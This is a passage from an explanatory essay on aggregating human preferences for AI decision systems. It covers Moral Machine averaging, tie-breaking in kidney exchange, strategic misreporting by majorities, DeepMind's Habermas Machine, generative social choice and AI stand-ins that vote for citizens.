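The software describes each outcome by 23 features. Twenty count characters of different types, such as pregnant women, female doctors and dogs. The others record the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. As in the food charity example, the software fits a Thurstone–Mosteller model with a linear score to each person's choices. This produces a list of weights for each person, called a preference vector.

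The software then averages these vectors one feature at a time. If one person's weight for sparing a child is 3 and another's is 1, the summary's weight is 2. Because the scores are linear, each outcome's score under the summary is the average of its scores under the separate models. In an emergency, the car only has to calculate one score for each outcome and choose the outcome with the highest score.

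The researchers also proved that, with a single summary model, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. The model gives each outcome a typical utility plus random noise, and each random draw produces one voter's ranking in an imaginary electorate. Suppose outcome A has a higher typical utility than outcome B. Then any ranking with A above B is at least as common in this electorate as the same ranking with A and B swapped. A voting rule will therefore put A at least level with B if it treats all voters and all outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for moving up someone's ranking. Borda count and most other well-known rules meet these conditions, so under each of them the outcome with the highest typical utility wins or ties for first. Removing losing outcomes from the list also never changes the Borda winner in this electorate.

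The voting rules agree because averaging has already replaced any camps among the voters with noise around one shared opinion. No summary model of this kind can generate an electorate like the film club, whose five voters formed two camps with very different rankings. The agreement therefore doesn't settle the argument between Borda and Condorcet.

Averaging can also change the result. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 2 units and 40% prefer B by 10. If each person's model votes, A wins with about 59% of the votes. The average preference is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8, so the summary chooses B. As with Ann and Ben, the 40% may feel more strongly or may just choose more consistently.

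To find out how often this happens, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the single summary model's choices with the results of a Borda vote based on all the separate models. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two outcomes to choose from and 95.1% when there were ten.

The test doesn't show whether the separate models described people accurately. Visitors made about 14 choices each, so many different sets of 23 weights would fit one person's answers equally well. In simulations with 20 voters and 20 features, models learned from 30 choices per person led to the right collective decision only 75% of the time. The Moral Machine has fewer choices per person but far more people, so averaging should largely cancel out random errors in their weights, but not errors they share.

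### Breaking ties between kidney transplants

A kidney exchange helps patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. Two such patients can swap donors if each donor's kidney suits the other patient, and larger groups can trade in a circle. An algorithm looks for a set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and often more than one set does.

Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A. The first pair can swap donors with either of the other two pairs. Both options allow two transplants and leave one type B patient waiting, and the standard algorithm picks between them arbitrarily. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used public judgements to break such ties.

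The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four attributes that should affect a patient's priority and four that should not. Eighty people said that age should count and 10 said it should not. Behaviour that affects health, such as diet and drug use, had 53 supporters and 5 opponents, and general health had 44 and 9. Whether the patient had dependents came fourth with 18 supporters, so the researchers used only the first three. So many people may have named age partly because the question mentioned it as an example.

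Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had previously drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. The researchers fitted a single Bradley–Terry model to all 8,092 answers.

| Age | Drinking | Other health | How often people chose this patient | Weight |
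|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94% | 1 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

Each weight is exp(u), where u is the patient's value in the Bradley–Terry formula. The predicted probability of choosing one patient over another is therefore the first patient's weight divided by the sum of both weights. For the top two patients, that is 1/1.236, or 81%.

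The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses the set of that size whose patients have the highest total weight. It never reduces the number of transplants to help a preferred patient, because nobody in the survey had compared, say, two patients of one type with three of another.

Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. Both algorithms matched about 62% of all pairs. The standard algorithm matched the eight types of patient at almost equal rates, while the adapted one matched the most preferred type nearly twice as often as the least preferred. Nearly all of this effect was on pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Type O patients can receive a kidney only from type O donors, so they compete for scarce matches.

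Noothigattu and colleagues object to these weights because choosing a young patient over an old one 90% of the time doesn't mean people think helping the young patient is nine times as valuable. The simulations suggest that this matters little for breaking ties. When Freedman and colleagues replaced the weights with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the same order, almost the same patients received kidneys. The objection would be much more serious if an exchange used the weights to decide whether one favoured patient should take priority over two others.

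### How a minority fares under averaging

The Moral Machine formula is used to resolve disagreements between people as well as to combine noisy answers. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies the effects of averaging in a population of two groups, where the members of each group share a preference vector of length 1.

Suppose 70% of people care only about how many lives the car saves, and 30% care only about sparing pedestrians. If each vector lists the weight on lives and then the weight on pedestrians, the majority's vector is (1, 0), the minority's is (0, 1), and the average is (0.7, 0.3). The groups disagree whenever one outcome is better on lives and the other is better for pedestrians. Under the average weights, the minority's preferred outcome wins only if its advantage on pedestrians is more than 7/3 times the other outcome's advantage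 on lives.

To find how often that happens, think of each vector as an arrow. The two groups' arrows are 90° apart, and the average lies arctan(0.3/0.7) = 23.2° from the majority's. If dilemmas are equally likely to differ in every direction, the minority wins 23.2/90, or 26%, of the disputes. This is less than its 30% share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups move further apart:

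| Angle between the groups | Cases they dispute | Disputes a 30% minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

When the groups want nearly opposite things, most of the minority's vector cancels against part of the majority's, and the average points mainly in the majority's direction. Averaging honest reports still gives this minority more influence than a majority vote on each dilemma, which it would lose every time.

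The minority loses this advantage if people report strategically. The majority could claim that its vector is (0.90, −0.43), as if it wanted the car to hit pedestrians. The average would then be (0.63, 0), which ranks outcomes only by lives saved, and the minority would win nothing. Lying in return wouldn't help the minority, because its honest report already moves the average as far from the majority's false report as possible.

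Neither group can now gain by changing its report alone, so the two reports form an equilibrium. It is a "pure-strategy" equilibrium because neither group chooses its report at random. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in every pure-strategy equilibrium of their model. If the groups are close to complete opposites, no such equilibrium exists: whatever the groups report, at least one could gain by changing its report. For a 70/30 split, this happens when the angle is about 155° or more.

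The model assumes that people can report any vector they like and know roughly what everyone else reports. Visitors to the Moral Machine answered a few random dilemmas on a research website, so they had little reason or opportunity to answer strategically. They would have more reason and more opportunity if a carmaker announced that it would use the answers. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of a group would not need to coordinate, as long as each knew the size of the groups and the direction of the average.

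The paper considers two alternatives to averaging. One is to take the median of each weight separately. Nobody in the example can then gain by lying, but the median vector is (1, 0), so the minority loses every dispute even if everyone is honest. The other is to pick a voter at random and follow that person's preferences. This also removes the incentive to lie, and it gives the minority its way 30% of the time on average, but it ignores everyone else's preferences. If the draw happens only once, there is a 30% chance that every car will follow the minority's view. If a new voter is drawn for each emergency, two cars in identical situations may do opposite things.

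### Asking the same people again

Both projects questioned each person only once. This is a problem if people would have answered differently a few days later.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and repeated the same six cases in every session. In the larger of their two studies, only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer. Participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time in the three cases on which almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time in the three controversial cases.

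People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. They were also less consistent when their fitted model gave the two patients similar scores. Random utility models predict this inconsistency in close cases, so it doesn't in itself count against them.

A change in how someone weighs the factors would be harder to deal with. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate linear model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 83% of pairs on average, compared with 78% for models of different people. Much of the disagreement between sessions probably comes from fitting a model to only about 60 answers. Even when simulated people followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs.

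Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. The models also differed slightly more as the time between sessions grew. One type of personal model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for people whose answers and models were both stable. Its predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse as more time passed since its training.

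Some participants relied more and more on whichever factor they considered most important. They may have been getting tired, in which case a designer should trust their early answers. Or they may have been working out what they really thought, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues point out that it's impossible to tell from the choices alone which explanation is right. In a formula based on a million people, random changes of mind would mostly cancel out, but a tendency to simplify when tired would not if most people shared it.

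### What comparisons leave out

Simple models predict moral choices well. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models on data from the ten-session studies. Linear models predicted 90% of choices in one study and 89% in the other. The researchers' own model, which can learn a threshold or curve for each factor, reached 90% in both.

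But a model can predict someone's choices without capturing their reasons. One participant cared much more about whether a patient had any dependents than about how many, and considered the years of life a transplant would add only if there were no dependents. A linear model missed both rules but was still right 76% of the time, compared with 78% for the model that found them. Capturing the reasons matters if a hospital has to explain to a patient why somebody else received the kidney.

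*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 20 interviews in which people often used the same factor for different reasons. Some prioritized patients who had waited a long time because their need was more urgent, some because they had suffered longer on dialysis, and others because it seemed fair. A single weight on waiting time can't distinguish these reasons, although they would lead to different decisions about a patient who has waited for years but is in no immediate danger. Four interviewees changed their opinions during the conversation, and six were unsure of their judgements.

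Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that the format of the questions is partly to blame. A person may have several priorities and no settled way of trading them off. Someone might feel strongly pulled both ways when asked whether a runaway trolley should hit their mother or a thousand strangers, but not care whether it hits an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If the survey forces a choice, both cases can produce the same inconsistent answers, and a Bradley–Terry model would treat both as near ties.

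Other priorities concern the whole pattern of decisions rather than any single case. Suppose someone thinks cars should not always sacrifice the same kind of person. This person would accept a car sparing either a man or a woman who are otherwise alike, as long as cars don't make the same choice every time. If the website makes them choose and they spare the woman, a linear model will learn to spare the woman in every such case, which is what they oppose. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases can't reveal the most extreme priorities of this kind, however many comparisons people make.

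They suggest letting people say they are undecided and asking them to describe their priorities directly. In their simulations, reports of indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn someone's preferences, because indecision shows that the person's priorities are either closely balanced or barely involved in the choice. Asking about priorities directly should also help with concerns about the overall pattern, but this is still largely untested.

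### Public judgement or public prejudice

The main argument for using public judgements is that somebody has to set the weights anyway. According to Freedman and colleagues, a committee usually sets the priorities in a kidney exchange, and its process is often opaque and ad hoc. An engineer who programs a car without asking anyone also makes a moral choice, possibly without noticing. A survey at least produces weights that outsiders can inspect and challenge. Noothigattu and colleagues note that philosophers have argued about the right principles for centuries. They see their formula as a fallback that designers can override where society agrees on an ethical or legal principle.

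Critics can reply that a prejudice doesn't become acceptable just because many people share it. The Moral Machine's features include gender, fitness and profession, and Noothigattu and colleagues themselves question whether gender or profession should help decide who lives. Averaging removes individual quirks but preserves a widely shared bias. The formula can even make a bias more extreme. If the average weight slightly favours executives over other adults, the car will spare the executive every time the outcomes are otherwise equal, even though the public is almost evenly divided.

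Designers can leave out features that people shouldn't use. Most people in Freedman and colleagues' first survey did not consider race an acceptable feature to use, and the second survey did not mention it. Other features can still carry bias indirectly. Some of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees opposed using criminal records for this reason, and one warned that obesity can reflect a person's social and economic circumstances.

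Who answers the questions also matters. Neither project drew a representative sample of the public, and participants in Freedman and colleagues' study had to guess how skin cancer in remission affects a patient's prospects, information a doctor could have given them. Freedman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, advise against using their weights in a real exchange, and recommend involving patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. Of the 20 people interviewed about kidney allocation, 13 thought AI could be useful, but 17 wanted hospitals to use it cautiously and with substantial human oversight.

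The case for public input is stronger in kidney exchange than in the car dilemmas because ties between sets of transplants occur in practice, a committee already sets priorities, and there is time to consult experts and correct mistakes. In both cases, the choice of features probably deserves more public scrutiny than the exact weights, since changing the weights while keeping their order had little effect on who received a kidney.

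### Letting people rule options out

A comparison shows which of two options someone prefers, but not whether they find either acceptable. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study rules that use both kinds of information. Each voter ranks the options and marks those they approve of. The rule then determines which options society should permit, possibly all or none, and leaves the final choice among the permitted options for later.

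The simplest rule permits every option that a fixed share of voters approve of, such as half. It is easy to understand, but it lets a majority permit something that a minority considers intolerable. Dong and colleagues therefore also study a rule that gives groups a veto in proportion to their size. A group can block an option if every member disapproves of it and the share of options they all rank above it exceeds the share of voters outside the group.

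Suppose a government is considering ten rules for driverless cars, two of which take gender into account. A group with 30% of the voters can block a rule if all its members disapprove of it and prefer at least eight of the others to it. If all the members rank the two gender-based rules last, they can block both, whatever the other 70% report. Averaging gave a minority of this size no such guarantee, because the majority could cancel its influence by misreporting.

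The paper's preferred version makes a group's power to block an option depend on how many voters approve of it. This prevents small groups from blocking something that nearly everyone accepts, but also weakens protection against a popular prejudice. The researchers tested their rules on five datasets, including political elections and moral dilemmas. Rules that lacked a form of protection in theory, such as protection for minorities, also failed to provide it in the data.

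This kind of veto wouldn't help a minority in the emergency itself. With only two outcomes, a group can rank at most half of the options above the one it opposes, so it needs more than half of the voters to block either one. The veto is more useful when people choose between general rules in advance, which also lets them judge the overall pattern of decisions. As with Borda, adding near-copies of an option can change the result. If eight of the ten proposals were slightly different gender-based rules, the same 30% could block only two of them.

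## The Habermas Machine: predicted votes on statements of a group's view

In Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a language model drafts statements for a small group to vote on, each meant to express what the members agree on. A preference model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who emphasised the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding.

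### From opinions to a group statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system in Britain on social and political questions. A group of up to five people spends about 15 minutes on each question:

1. Each member privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model reads all the paragraphs and drafts a set of candidate statements, for example 32.
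3. A personalised reward model predicts how much each member would agree with each draft. The software turns these predictions into one ranking per member.
4. The Schulze method, a voting rule, combines the predicted rankings. The members see the leading drafts and rank them, and the same rule picks a winner from these real rankings.
5. Each member writes a critique of the winning statement. The language model drafts revised statements that take the critiques into account, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.
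6. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

All the members share one reward model. Its predictions are personal because it takes a member's own words as input and estimates whether someone who wrote them would like a particular draft. Participants in the food charity's project answered dozens of comparisons before software could vote for them, whereas a newcomer to the Habermas Machine only has to write a paragraph. But the model then has no information about the person except that paragraph.

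DeepMind trained the reward model on earlier participants' rankings, much as developers train reward models for chat assistants. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that this small, dated model predicted people's preferences better than a large general-purpose model without special training for the task. The team also tested versions of the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election was the main reason people endorsed its statements.

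### How the Schulze method breaks a cycle

The Schulze method can pick a winner even when majority votes go round in a circle. Suppose seven people rank drafts A, B and C as follows:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B |

A beats B by 5 votes to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3, so none of the three beats both of the others. The Schulze method compares chains of victories. A chain's strength is the number of votes for the winning side in its weakest victory.

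| From | To | Strongest chain | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A beats B (5) | 5 |
| B | A | B beats C (5), C beats A (4) | 4 |
| A | C | A beats B (5), B beats C (5) | 5 |
| C | A | C beats A (4) | 4 |
| B | C | B beats C (5) | 5 |
| C | B | C beats A (4), A beats B (5) | 4 |

One draft ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back. A therefore ranks above B and C, and wins. With three drafts, this has the same result as ignoring the narrowest victory in the circle, here C's 4–3 win over A. A majority winner, if there is one, always ranks first, because no chain of victories leads to it.

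The example uses seven people because, with only five people who rank the drafts without ties, there is never a clear winner when three drafts beat each other in a circle. Each person's ranking can agree with at most two of the three victories, so the winning sides have at most ten votes in total. Each victory needs at least three votes, so at least two victories are by 3–2, and at least two drafts tie for first place.

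The Schulze method suits a system that writes its own options because adding near-copies of one draft can't help or harm other drafts, provided everyone ranks the copies next to each other. DeepMind's software removed only exact duplicates, so near-copies could remain in the list. In the film club, adding C changed the Borda winner, but the Schulze winner is A with or without C.

However, the Schulze method belongs to the family of rules that can go wrong when they use predicted rankings, which is why the food charity's designers chose Borda. The Habermas Machine partly makes up for this by asking people to rank the leading drafts themselves. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) reports that people see only the top four. They can overrule a wrong prediction about a draft they see, but they can't bring back a good draft that a wrong prediction kept off the list.

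### An earlier version that compared welfare functions

An earlier version of the system combined predicted approval scores instead of rankings. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used a family of welfare functions, which turn individual scores into one score for the group:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

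Here u₁ is the first person's predicted approval, n is the number of people, and α sets how much the function favours people with low scores. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average. When α is 1, the formula is undefined, so W is defined as the nth root of the product of the scores. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score in the group.

Suppose four people would rate one draft 7 and the fifth would rate it 2, while all five would rate another draft 5.

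| α | Scores 7, 7, 7, 7, 2 | Scores 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 6.0 | 5.0 | First draft |
| 1 | 5.4 | 5.0 | First draft |
| 2 | 4.7 | 5.0 | Second draft |
| Unlimited (lowest score) | 2.0 | 5.0 | Second draft |

Changing the function made no reliable difference to a group's average agreement or to the agreement of its least satisfied member. Even the version that maximised the average produced higher agreement from the least satisfied member than rival systems did. A likely explanation is that the software chose from only 16 drafts based on the same few opinions, so a draft that pleased most people usually didn't upset anyone very much. The choice of function may still matter when the drafts differ more.

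The study involved 3,211 people in Britain. More than 70% of the time, groups preferred the system's statements to those of the same language model without special training. Training the model to write better drafts increased people's agreement about three times as much as selecting the best of the 16 drafts did, whereas in the 2024 system the selection step mattered most.

People also preferred the best of three machine-written statements to the best opinion written by another member of their group 65% of the time. This was an easy test, because the other members had been giving their own opinions rather than looking for agreement.

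About half the questions divided the group that discussed them. On 41% of those questions, at least one of the system's statements won at least mild agreement from everyone in the group.

Bakker and colleagues also checked whether the system was just writing statements that anyone would like. They sometimes withheld one or two people's opinions from the model without telling those people. The people left out agreed with the resulting statements less than the others did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but rated the quality of the writing about the same. The statements therefore reflected the particular opinions in the group, although the difference was modest.

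Tessler and colleagues (2026) explain that the later switch from scores to rankings avoids comparing how strongly different people feel and may reduce what people gain by exaggerating.

### What the 2024 experiments found

The 2024 study had 5,734 participants and used versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. Its results describe what models of that period could do, and current models write much better.

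Participants preferred the AI's statements to human ones in 56% of cases, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. They also rated the AI's as clearer, more informative and less biased.

The human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* explains that the researchers picked one person at random from each group of six to write a statement for the other five, and that this statement did not go through a round of critique and revision. The experiment shows that the system could do slightly better than an ordinary member of the public, and in seconds instead of minutes, but it did not compare the system with an experienced mediator.

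Groups were also less divided after using the system. Agreement rose by eight percentage points, according to Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind’s AI may ease culture war tensions, say researchers*. If agreement means the share of people on the majority's side, this is equivalent to two people in every 25 changing sides. Agreement did not change significantly in groups whose members shared their opinions without a mediator.

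However, opinions also moved towards the majority in groups that preferred the human mediator's statement. The benefit may therefore come from having someone write a joint statement, whether a human or an AI. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) summarises a talk in which Tessler described the changes of opinion as small but significant, and said that deeply entrenched disagreements were largely unaffected.

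The researchers measured the minority's influence by comparing numerical summaries of the meaning of each statement and each opinion. The minority's influence roughly matched its share of the group in the first statement and exceeded that share in the statement revised after the critiques. The researchers explain the increase by suggesting that people in the minority had more to criticise in the first statement, so the revision mainly addressed their critiques.

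This extra influence gives a minority some protection, but it could also reward people for complaining. Participants saw no significant difference in how well the AI and human statements included the minority's position.

The team repeated the experiment with a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the British population, and got similar results. In surveys, participants usually said they had influenced the outcome and almost never said they had felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. None of these discussions had political consequences, so the participants had little reason to misstate their opinions or resist a compromise.

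### Larger groups and fairer predictions

The 2026 paper considers whether such systems could ease what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. It is hard to involve many people, give them equal influence and have them think carefully about the issues at the same time. Elections achieve the first two, while a small citizens' assembly achieves the last two. The paper mentions that an American consultation with patients, doctors and advocates on who should receive donated kidneys took 20 years.

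For people to have equal influence, the reward model must be about equally accurate for everyone. It may misjudge people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, and an error has the same effect as miscounting their ballot. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people their predicted rankings and letting them correct these. The software could also ask someone a follow-up question when its prediction of their preference is uncertain.

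The result also depends on the drafts. Even if every vote is predicted correctly, an election between 32 statements is of little use to someone whose view appears in none of them. The 2024 system had no mechanism to ensure that its drafts covered the full range of opinions in the group.

The paper proposes working in stages to involve more people. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and the system would write a statement for each table. It would then group these statements into ten clusters of ten, combine each cluster into one statement, and combine the resulting ten statements into one. Residents could read the statements at every stage and see where their view had dropped out.

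Working in stages can also distort the result. If each stage followed its majority, a view could win with the support of only 216 people out of 1,000, six at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Assigning people to tables at random makes such an extreme case very unlikely, but leaves a 20% minority outnumbered at almost every table.

The original system did not check whether people's opinions were based on accurate information. The 2026 paper suggests that an AI assistant could answer factual questions and help people express their views before the group stage, but warns that an assistant that builds rapport with someone could also manipulate them. It also notes that the system relies on people stating their opinions sincerely, and that regular users might learn to influence the result by misstating their opinions.

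### Several statements instead of one

A single statement may be the wrong goal for a group that really disagrees. Generative social choice, which Fish, Procaccia and others proposed in 2023, instead produces a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to their support. Revel and Pénigaud describe how it works.

Suppose 100 residents are to have five statements, so that each statement stands for 20 people.

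1. A language model tries to write the statement that would most satisfy its 20th most satisfied reader.
2. A model predicts how each resident would rate the statement. The 20 who would like it most count as represented.
3. The software sets those 20 aside and repeats the process with everyone else until it has five statements.

If 60 residents want a bus lane and 40 want to keep the parking spaces, and each group dislikes the other's statements, the result will be three statements for the bus lane and two for parking. The Habermas Machine would look for one statement acceptable to as many residents as possible.

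Generative social choice provably satisfies a version of justified representation, a property that ensures large enough groups are represented. Whenever 20 residents would all rate the same statement at least 6 out of 7, at least one of them ends up with a statement they rate at least 6. The same is true for any other rating in place of 6.

This is because all of those 20 people were still waiting at the start of the round in which the software first set any of them aside. There was therefore a possible statement that 20 waiting people would rate 6 or more. The software chooses the statement whose 20th-highest rating is best, so everyone it sets aside in that round must rate the chosen statement at least 6.

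The guarantee covers only one member of the group, and the other 19 may get statements they like less. It also assumes that the language model finds the best possible statement each time and predicts ratings correctly. In practice, the model didn't adjust its drafts well to the required number of supporters, so the researchers also had it write drafts from clusters or random samples of opinions.

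They tested the method with 100 people, but gave the model at most 20 people's opinions at a time because it could not process more. Its predicted ratings were significantly associated with people's real ones. However, people liked statements that a language model wrote directly about as much as the method's statements. That comparison does not test proportionality, because a set of statements can be popular on average and still leave out a fifth of the population.

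### Objections to machine-made consensus

Several critics argue that agreement is not the purpose of deliberation. In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra writes that deliberation should also explore conflicting values, and that the Habermas Machine may find wording that hides a conflict. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) similarly concludes that the machine's design overemphasises agreement and limits people to producing and rating opinions. Some critics also point out that Habermas himself did not say discussion should be organised to produce consensus.

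The system's designers reply that common ground can include an agreed account of a disagreement, such as "we agree on X but not on Y". A statement like this would help a parliament decide what to debate next. But the system selects the drafts it predicts people will like, and people may prefer a comfortable compromise to a frank description of their differences. Producing several statements avoids this problem more reliably. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes another option, which is to require every draft to name an unresolved conflict.

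Sætra also objects that participants never speak to each other. The study measured whether they agreed with a statement, but not whether they came to trust or respect people on the other side. Tessler has conceded that the approach is "minimally deliberative" and loses the emotional cues and personal bonds of a meeting.

Keeping people apart also stops anyone from dominating the discussion, and people may be more candid when others don't know who holds which view. The finding that opinions didn't shift without a mediator is weak evidence against ordinary discussion, because sharing opinions is not the same as spending a weekend in a room together. Combining software mediation with direct discussion seems more promising than using either alone. The 2026 paper cites a study of a platform where software moderated video discussions. Participants rated these discussions as highly as ones with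 human moderators.

The operator also has a great deal of power, because it chooses the question, the instructions for the drafting model, the voting rule and when to stop. For the 2022 study, DeepMind's researchers had a language model generate 3,500 questions and removed almost 600 that they thought were likely to attract extremist views or discriminatory language. This was sensible in an experiment, but a government could use the same power to keep an awkward subject off the agenda.

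The designers answer that the voting rule is at least explicit, so outsiders can inspect it and argue for another. This is an advantage over asking a chatbot to summarise everyone's opinions. But the question and the drafts are harder to inspect, and they may matter more than the rule, since changing the rule for combining scores had no reliable effect in the 2022 experiment. Human organisers have similar power, and Revel and Pénigaud note that citizens' assemblies have so far struggled to redefine the questions their sponsors give them.

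Selecting statements by predicted approval could also favor vague ones. Almost everyone can accept that "the government should consider the needs of all road users", but it doesn't help decide whether to build a bus lane. Participants found the machine's statements informative in groups of five, where a draft can address each person's concerns. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the same method might produce short, bland statements in much larger groups.

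Critiques provide some protection, since anyone can complain that a statement avoids the question. But in a group of 1,000, no participant could read all the opinions to check whether the statement represents them fairly or includes views that nobody expressed. Zaghouani proposes linking each clause to the contributions behind it. The software would remove a contribution and rewrite the clause to see whether it changes. Participants could then challenge clauses that misrepresent them, and would have to approve the final text. Researchers have yet to test this design.

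### Discovering views without deciding for people

Revel and Pénigaud argue that people should use such systems to discover what a population thinks, and never to make binding decisions. Their main reason is that a population has no single collective will, because the result depends on the voting rule and on how people are asked for their opinions. A group statement is therefore one of several reasonable pictures of the group. They compare it to a compass, which helps travellers find their way but doesn't prescribe a route.

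They also think that binding decisions need a procedure people can understand. People can see that each ballot in an election counts once, but they can't see in the same way that a language model has given equal attention to 1,000 paragraphs. A language model can also produce a plausible justification for almost anything, and it isn't accountable for a decision as an elected politician is. If people came to regard the system as wiser than themselves, they might also stop challenging its conclusions.

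One could reply that elections are crude too, and that a government that followed carefully written group statements might be more responsive than one that hears from voters every few years. Revel and Pénigaud answer that democracy needs a gap between what people want and any official account of it, so that people can always say the account is wrong. The designers of the Habermas Machine agree that it should not make binding policy on its own. In the experiments, predicted votes only narrowed the drafts, and people made the final choice. AI representatives that deliberate without the people they represent would remove that check.

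Advisory statements can still be misused. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present a group statement as unanimous when it isn't, or use it to justify a policy the group never endorsed. Officials could also run the process several times and publish only the result that suits them. Publishing the opinions, rejected drafts and final votes for every run would make these misuses easier to detect, but some people would then write less candidly.

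## AI stand-ins that answer or vote in citizens' place

In the Habermas Machine, people write the opinions and make the final choice. Some newer systems leave both jobs to AI stand-ins, also called digital twins, which are models that answer or vote in a particular person's place. A stand-in is usually a language model with some information about the person it represents in its prompt.

Stand-ins have three main uses: estimating what a population thinks, filling in answers for people who did not respond to a survey, and casting or negotiating votes for people who are absent. Which errors matter depends on the use. A pollster can tolerate mistakes about individuals if they cancel out in the total, but a stand-in that votes on a new bus route for a citizen needs to get that person's own view right.

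### How a language model represents a person

The simplest method is to give the model a few demographic facts and ask how, say, a 45-year-old Republican nurse in Ohio would answer a question. The prompt can also include the person's answers to hundreds of other questions or the transcript of a long interview. Designers can also fine-tune the model by training it further on real people's answers, so that it learns which opinions tend to go with which characteristics.

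To estimate public opinion, researchers weight the stand-ins so that the group matches the census in age, education and so on, then add up their answers, much as they would with a survey. Asking the model for the probability of each answer works better than asking for a single answer. Suppose 100 people have identical profiles and 60 of them support a proposal. If every stand-in gives the most likely answer, the total will be 100 in favor, whereas adding up a 60% probability of yes for each person gives the correct total of 60.

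For a collective decision, the stand-ins can compare or rank the options, and a voting rule such as the Borda count or the Schulze method combines the results.

### A test with Brazilian policy proposals

In 2018 César Hidalgo, now at the Toulouse School of Economics, proposed "augmented democracy", in which citizens train software agents to represent them. In an election, voters have to choose between bundles of policies. With an agent, a citizen could support one candidate's energy policy and another's tax policy without having to study every proposal.

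*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested part of this idea with data from a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The site showed volunteers random pairs of proposals from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro and asked which they preferred. The 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices among 67 proposals.

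The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants. The models then predicted the other half's choices from facts such as their age, education and political leaning. LLaMA-2 got 77% right, and three of the others got about 70%.

A simpler method is to assume that left-wing voters always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule can't predict. But all six models were more accurate for left-wing and university-educated participants, and some models' answers often changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals.

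Gudiño and colleagues then asked whether predictions could improve estimates from a small sample. They treated the 267 participants as the whole population and calculated each proposal's win rate. Win rates from a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, matched those of the full group poorly, with an R² of about 30% (100% would be a perfect match). Adding a model's predictions for about 50 more people raised the R² to about 75%. With a 25% sample, adding predictions raised it by only 7 to 10 percentage points.

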